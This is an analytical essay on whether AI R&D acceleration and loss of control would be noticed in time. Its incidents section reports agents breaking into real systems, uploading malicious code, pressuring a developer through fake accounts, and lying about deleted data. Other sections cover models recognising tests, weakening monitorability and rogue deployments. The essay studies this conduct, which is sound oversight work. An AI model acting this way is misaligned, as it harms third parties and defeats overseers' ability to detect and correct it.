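In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The next day, Cotra went a little further, saying that from her reading of the report and the policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

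Anthropic agreed within days, on slightly different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a second amendment to the prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

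### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A doubling may sound modest. Cotra argues that AI must have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten to produce it.

Her first step separates progress in software from growth in computing power. Training compute did not start growing faster, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, doubling the total means multiplying progress in methods by

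1 + 1/s

Methods must now be improving three times as fast as before if they supplied half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times on reasonable assumptions, but widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her second step is about how researchers find better methods, which takes ideas and the computing power to test them. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. With computing power fixed, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights, as this table shows.

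| Weight of labour in the formula | Labour needed to double the speed | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, and each later one takes more work. Anthropic could not hire people fast enough to make up for this, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress, the necessary increase is perhaps ten times, up from four to nine, though she calls this very uncertain.

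Her estimate has some support from Anthropic's staff, who reckoned that internal models made them about twelve times faster. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR had also criticised the staff survey in the February risk report, partly because people are bad at judging such speedups. The agreement between ten and twelve might easily be a coincidence.

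The same arithmetic can support optimism or alarm. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, extra labour adds rather little. Under Cotra's assumptions, going from twice the old pace to four times would take about another fivefold increase in labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder, which can reassure people who expect a bottleneck. But AI systems would supply the labour, and better ones might supply five times as much quite soon. If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's figures can't be used to tell which is happening, because they give one average pace for a whole year and don't show whether it was still rising at the end. A company can hold a steady doubled pace without having passed the threshold in the feedback model, above which each improvement makes the next one come faster.

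### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which contains a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

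This was surprising because improvements in loss normally get smaller. Each tenfold increase in training compute usually removes about the same fraction of the loss that a model could still avoid. If that fraction is a tenth, the avoidable loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and then to 0.81. Computing power would therefore have had to grow extremely fast to produce a sevenfold speed-up on its own.

Seven is above OpenAI's threshold of five, but this does not show that the company has passed its Critical level. Its framework counts generations of models and does not define a generation in terms of loss. The framework also requires AI to have caused the improvement, and a record of losses does not identify a cause. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it seems to regard the largest changes as still ahead. If two governments had adopted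 OpenAI's threshold as a treaty limit, they could disagree about whether this record showed that the company had broken it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment.

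About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave AI more of the credit. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He seems to have meant only that AI helps build its successors, a much weaker claim than saying that the gains build on each other without limit.

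Something may have changed in those weeks, but the two statements need not conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady. AI could be supplying that extra effort at Google DeepMind, which would make it essential to the company's progress even though the pace had not risen. However large AI's role became, such a company would not meet Anthropic's threshold until its pace rose.

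The three companies' figures can't show whether AI research was speeding up across the industry, because Anthropic used an index of test results, OpenAI used prediction loss and Google DeepMind used an internal index. Each company also chose when to publish. OpenAI's acceleration began early in the year, but the public first saw the record of it in late November.

### Where the delay came from

If the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's threshold, the company's announcement on 10 November came almost four months late. If no model had yet crossed it, as Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 suggests, the announcement was a forecast and may have been early. The evidence does not rule out either possibility.

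Part of this uncertainty comes from the threshold itself, because nothing special happens to a research programme when its pace rises from 1.97 to 2.03 times some earlier rate. Even with better records, people would still disagree about which earlier period to use and how confident an expectation has to be. That vagueness makes the date of a crossing debatable by weeks or months, but it doesn't explain why informed outsiders were wrong about the general size of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

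The difficulty of measuring progress explains more of the delay. At the old rate of 13.6 AECI points a year, doubling the pace adds a little over one point a month. Anthropic had treated one point as within the margin of error for Opus 4.7, so a doubling would probably have to last several months before it stood out, even if the company finished a new model every month. The tests are also becoming less able to measure progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure" in the title of a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Inspectors with the same access as METR would have faced the same problem, and after eleven weeks METR's alternative analyses still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

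For people outside Anthropic, though, much of the delay came from late disclosure. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone could be read reassuringly, as a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models that Anthropic was using internally. Estimates of the acceleration in the documentation for Anthropic's new models had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 times for a Haiku model, before METR reached 1.9. These were successive estimates of much the same change, so they do not prove that the pace was rising from week to week.

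METR calculated 1.97 from figures that were already in the private version of the August report. Its assessment came twelve weeks after the public version was published. A government entitled to see the private version could have had almost the same warning in August, although with as much uncertainty as Anthropic had. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. The regular reporting proposed in September's joint warning would be less confrontational.

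All of this could have happened without bad faith on Anthropic's part. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it more access than METR had expected and let it reveal that redactions had affected its findings. It also had commercial reasons to keep the details from competitors. A government bound by a treaty would have similar and probably stronger reasons to understate how fast its laboratories were moving. METR's arrangement depended on the company's goodwill. According to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

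### What the delay cost

The late recognition seems to have done little direct harm. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and people were still directing the most important research in October. But four months at double speed took Anthropic's models about four months further than the old trend would have. Any precautions the company would have taken on crossing the threshold also started later. Until November, people debating Amodei's call to slow down had to rely on public estimates, such as "at least 1.5 times" for Opus 5.5, that were lower or vaguer than the company's private one.

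The upstream line worked as it should. A company crossed it, or came very close, while the situation was still recoverable, and the safety margin absorbed the delay in noticing. The events of 2026 therefore give limited support to the argument that decisive jumps become visible only afterwards. People struggled to tell whether Anthropic had passed a particular point, but they could tell that research was speeding up well before it escaped human direction, and the company had publicly described it as significantly faster in August. Those who expect gradual change would say they predicted this kind of warning.

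There is less reason to expect that the next warning will come in time. In the worked example from September's joint warning, AI research goes from twice its old pace to ten times that pace in about six months. If recognising the doubling took four months, about two months would remain before the tenfold pace. The example assumes that AI already does all the research, which was not true of Anthropic in 2026, so the real interval may be much longer. But the same delay matters more as the pace rises. Four months would bring 20 months of progress at five times the old pace, and more than three years of progress at ten times.

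## Whether a loss of control would show itself

A company has to work with noisy data to measure how fast its research is moving. Checking whether it still controls its AI systems is harder because those systems can also affect what it sees.

Control is also an ability, and people often find out whether they have an ability only by trying to use it. A driver whose brakes have failed may notice nothing wrong until pressing the pedal. People could likewise lose the ability to stop or replace an AI system months before anyone tried to.

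### Sudden and slow loss

In a sudden loss of control, a system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it. In a slow loss, the system may do everything they ask, but they gradually become unable to do without it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) credits Yoshua Bengio with a similar distinction between active loss, in which the system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

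The clearest sign of a sudden loss of control would be a command to stop that had no effect, but operators would give that command only if they knew the system was running and disliked what it was doing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected them to get substantially better at this within months. Even a rogue deployment that was easy to shut down would be out of control until somebody found it. The evidence would probably be indirect, such as unexplained use of computing power.

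In a slow loss of control, the command to stop would still work, but it would become harder and harder to use. Suppose the operator of an electricity grid switches off its AI for one day a year. In the first year, engineers run the grid by hand without trouble. In the fourth, they need a week to prepare. By the eighth, nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand, and the company cancels the exercise. Anyone who compared the yearly results would see the loss coming. A company that never held the exercise might learn of its dependence only when the AI failed.

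AI companies already depend on AI to oversee AI. After several security incidents in 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models wrote and did. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, one person working full time would have needed about 80 years to read those, and some transcripts record a day or more of activity. Anthropic could have used another company's model or checked a sample by hand, so it has not lost control here. But it relies on Claude to find out what Claude has done, and it could not do a search of this size without AI.

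### Tests that a model recognises

Developers test a model before release partly to find out whether it would act against them. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, because a model waiting to make a treacherous turn would also behave well.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, which means AI behaving in ways its developers do not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not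 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals, but this becomes less reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Developers also measure capability with tests, and a model could do badly on them on purpose. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. However, its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that hidden capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and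 that models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has measured how often this recognition occurs. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The model was not necessarily sure, and it might have behaved just as well without the suspicion, but the testers can't easily tell whether it would have.

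Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour, but in all but 40 of them the model writes that it suspects a test. If every result counted, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misbehaviour was below 0.3 per cent. If the model may behave differently when it suspects a test, only the other 40 results are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. With no failures in 40 tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, a model doing 1,000 tasks a day could misbehave 70 times a day. Even the 40 results might mislead, since the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

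Test awareness also makes it harder to tell whether newer models are safer. Anthropic simulated one of the year's incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. Both explanations fit the same scores, but only improved training would make the models safer outside tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026),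 Cotra complains more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

If tests are unreliable, developers can watch models while they work. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Some of the most useful evidence is visible reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used interviews with 25 experts to set out how oversight could degrade. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) followed in December and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. Models now solve more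 hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. UK AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Developers are therefore losing some of their ability to monitor models while test results are becoming less trustworthy.

### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions on real systems. These cases give some idea of how long a developer takes to notice such actions.

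| What happened | When the model acted | When the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot | During a monitored run | Within 15 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Found and reported about two months later |
| Three Claude models attacked real systems during tests | Before the end of July | By 30 July, in a search of past transcripts |
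| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test | January | August |
| OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki | May | Apparently months before the public learned of it in September |

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites the quickest detection as an example of monitoring that worked. A person began reviewing the case three minutes after the alert, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. The false tip concerned unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026). *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months without disclosing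 it.

In the three cases Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, including the record of the January break-in, which Anthropic discovered while gathering material for METR.

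Earlier in the year METR (2026) had reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The January break-in had already happened, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about this event, the most relevant one. The public record was still accurate, because the break-in involved an early version in a private test. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company discovered an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

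Anthropic also needed time to understand what it had found. On 30 July it said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. About six weeks later it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Researchers re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, giving it clearer signs that the systems were real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back.

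People who expect a loss of control to give warning can reply that these failures were small, and people noticed them and contained the damage. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Rein thinks current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. Even the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done and failed. On this evidence, AI systems try to hide misbehaviour before they are good at it, which gives developers a chance to prepare.

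Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system, built in response to the incidents, that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Senate responded with a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president gave evidence, published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI responded by no longer allowing internet access by default.

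This reply is right that the harm was limited, but that was largely because each model was working alone on a narrow task, and not always because anyone detected the problem. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody noticed the January break-in until seven months later. A model trying to keep itself running would have had from January to August to do so. One of Anthropic's models stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs, so the company thinks its stopping may have been luck.

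The known cases are also only the ones that somebody found, which is why UK AISI treats its counts of detected cheating in tests as lower bounds. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found no further incident as serious as the four, which is evidence that there were few others. But the search relied on Claude's judgement, and AI reviewers can make the same mistakes as the model they review. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

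The incidents are better evidence about recklessness than about deliberate concealment. A reckless model has no reason to save its worst behaviour for later, so small accidents will probably come before large ones. But a model waiting to make a treacherous turn would avoid small failures, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether any such model exists.

### Indications and warning

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want to organise evidence of this kind using "indications and warning", a military intelligence method that American agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators of a loss of control.

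| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developers' |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or human help beyond its permissions |
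| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues an unintended goal that looked right in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned over time |

All seven signs had already appeared in experiments or ordinary use by February 2026. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after people had told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. People have seen every one of these signs without losing control, so another example is only a weak warning.

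The framework therefore grades how often and where the signs appear, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 in a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

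Level 5 only confirms that control has been lost, while the lower levels are meant to come before the loss. An attempt at self-preservation is a warning if the system fails to avoid shutdown, but may be the loss itself if it succeeds. The framework doesn't indicate how long the step from level 4 to level 5 would take, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it, since loss of control in this sense is still hypothetical. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that as AI systems act with less human input, organisations could lose meaningful control before they recognise the signs.

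Even known events can be hard to grade. During UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. That looks like deception, manipulation and attempted unauthorised access in a single case, which is one of the marks of level 4. But it happened in a government evaluation, which suggests level 1. Two governments that had agreed to act at level 3 could disagree about whether this incident reached that level.

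Some of the indicators would give more reliable warning than others. An army can't invade without moving troops and fuel, so analysts can watch for those movements whatever the enemy says. Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the closest equivalent for AI. To keep running outside human control, a system would need computing power, and the owners of the computers might notice some was missing. Scheming and deception are less useful as warnings, since people are least likely to see them when they succeed.

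The list gives hardly any warning of a slow loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but all seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems, and none measures how much people depend on them. If the systems were honest and obedient, the scale could stay at level 0 while people forgot how to manage without them. To detect this early, institutions would have to keep testing whether they could still do the work themselves, as the grid operator did until it cancelled its yearly exercise.

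## Whether the proxies keep tracking the danger

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, which seemed too small to threaten a major navy. German designers saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines, and by 1933 they had a ship of about that size which could outgun any cruiser and outrun almost any battleship. It was somewhat over the limit, but the extra weight explains only part of its strength, so tonnage had become a poor guide to how dangerous a ship was.

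The same could happen to an upstream line for AI. If governments can't count on seeing a runaway in research or a loss of control as it happens, they have to rely on a proxy. A proxy that tracks the danger when they choose it may no longer track it two years later.

### What researchers think of red lines

The interviews described earlier, in which AI researchers found red lines hard to specify, took place in August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 came from a search of the literature on self-improvement, eight from conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

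Supporters and opponents of red lines both saw that the more concrete a line is, the worse it fits the risk. The study calls this the specification problem. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger directly, but an inspector would have nothing to measure, and a broad reading might cover ordinary software that makes other programs run faster. A limit of 80 per cent on a named test is easy to check, but a model might exceed it and still be useless at research. One former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor", but also the most trustworthy.

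One participant, a researcher at a leading company, suggested a time horizon of 40 hours as a milestone and guessed that reaching it might take another five doublings. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by then, but people were still directing the most important parts of it. A treaty that stopped development at 40 hours would therefore have stopped it before full self-improvement. Nobody knows by how much, so it is hard to say whether 40 hours would have been a good line or a needlessly early one.

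The study can't show how common these opinions are. Only one in seven people invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in self-improvement than most. A single researcher devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. But the specification problem would be just as serious if only one participant had raised it.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned a larger group in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 experts, most of them from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In September and October 2024, 166 participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

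Most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, authorities could enforce, and new technology would not make obsolete. They disagreed about training compute, which some liked because it is easy to measure and others distrusted because developers could game it and it might soon stop working. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, but reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold.

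Schuett and colleagues did not ask participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and acknowledge that the survey questions may have implied that they were. Few participants could have had much experience with reasoning models, which make training compute a worse proxy, because OpenAI had released its first, o1-preview, only that September.

### Training compute

The best-known compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Models above the threshold are still allowed, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can add a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users,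 and can change the threshold as methods improve.

The draft treaty relies on an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. A developer could then build the same model with about a ninth of the permitted computation, or stay just under the limit and build a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^25 operations two years earlier.

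The drift would be much greater if research sped up. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's methods were improving two to three times as fast as before. If methods everywhere improved that quickly, the computation needed would fall 9-fold to 27-fold a year instead of threefold.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Operations needed after two years for what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
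| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 27-fold | 1.4 × 10^22 |

The last figure is barely above the level at which the draft treaty would let anyone train a model without permission. These calculations assume that better methods help small models as much as large ones, which may be too pessimistic. A strict cap might also slow the drift, since researchers often need large experiments to learn which methods work. Even so, a compute threshold becomes outdated fastest when AI is accelerating research, which is the danger it is meant to guard against.

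Training compute also leaves out the computation used when people run the model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they generally do better on hard problems when given more computation. Repeated attempts also help. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and a computer can check the answers, it has about a 90 per cent chance of finding a correct one in 22 attempts. The AI Act counts the computation that goes into training, including the production of artificial training data, but not the computation used for those 22 attempts.

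This omission matters most inside AI companies, where self-improvement would begin. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that the companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much computation as the public does. An inspector who knew only how much computation went into training could badly underestimate what such a company's research systems can do.

Developers can also transfer abilities from one model to another. One participant in Field and colleagues' study expected companies to train a very large model, keep it private, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. A rule that counted only the computation used to train the cheaper model directly would miss most of the computation that contributed to its abilities.

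### Task length

A time horizon avoids these problems because it measures what a model can do, however the model came to be able to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

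p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half. The model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon if *b* is 1, and on tasks a sixteenth as long if *b* is 0.5. Models would therefore reach a two-month threshold two to four doublings of *h* later if it were based on 80 per cent success rather than 50 per cent, so a treaty would have to specify the success rate as well as the task length.

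By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the same model, estimated 87 hours.

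The interval for Mythos Preview covers about 2.7 doublings. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so the top of the interval is almost ten months of progress beyond the bottom. Uncertainty about a single model could use up nearly all of the three-doubling safety margin in the earlier example.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but this can help only temporarily. Longer tasks cost more to test on people, and the problem returns as soon as models master them. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks ten times as long would be enough for about a year.

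METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is sturdier than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months, each way. METR (2026) had earlier found that most reasonable changes to its statistical model lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent AI systems and often raised the 80 per cent ones.

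Governments can therefore trust the horizon's growth rate more than its value at any one time. A red line set at a two-month horizon, however, depends on the value. A rule based on the growth rate would use the stronger evidence, but it would take longer to apply because estimating the rate requires measurements from several models.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for a safety margin counted in doublings, because nobody knows how hard the doublings between a week and two months will be. Lewis (2026), in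 *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has this defect, because no test score has a unit that always represents the same increase, as a degree Celsius does.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. Most of METR's original tasks had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check, and Epoch AI found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

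Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons he extrapolated from test scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Negotiators could allow for a fixed gap of this size when they chose the line, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so any allowance would soon be wrong. For now the error makes a limit on task length stricter than it looks, since models reach the line before they can do equally long pieces of real research. The error could also reverse. If judgement is what today's models lack, a new training method might supply it and make AI able to run a research programme, while barely changing the measured horizon because the test consists mostly of checkable tasks.

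### Company tests and staff surveys

AI companies can test models on their own research problems, which are closer to the danger than anything METR can build from outside. But these tests become too easy to measure further progress, too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Mythos Preview completed two of the three research tasks that Anthropic expected to take an expert more than 40 hours. If another model completed all three, the test could not show whether it was slightly or vastly better than Mythos Preview.

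When tests can no longer show what models can do, companies can ask their staff. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report. In its May review, METR criticised the survey's framing, coarse answer choices, small sample and miscounting of one reply.

One reply can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. The company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of its researchers would say yes. If one had said yes, the limit would be about 22 per cent. These limits account only for sampling error. The researchers might all be wrong about the model, and they might know that a "yes" could delay their own work.

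METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It relied instead on its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since companies use new models internally before outsiders learn much about them. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

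### Comparing the proxies

No proxy here is good at everything a treaty would need.

| Proxy | Can outsiders measure it? | Is it known before training? | Is it hard to game? | Is it tied to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, through chips and data centres | Yes | Fairly, if the rule counts all related training | Loosely, and less each year |
| Time horizon | Yes, with access to the model | No, though trends allow a forecast | Not very | Fairly closely for checkable work, poorly for judgement |
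| Company tests | Only if the company cooperates | No | No | Closely, until models pass them all |
| Staff surveys | Only if the company cooperates | No | No | Closely in subject, but the answers are unreliable |

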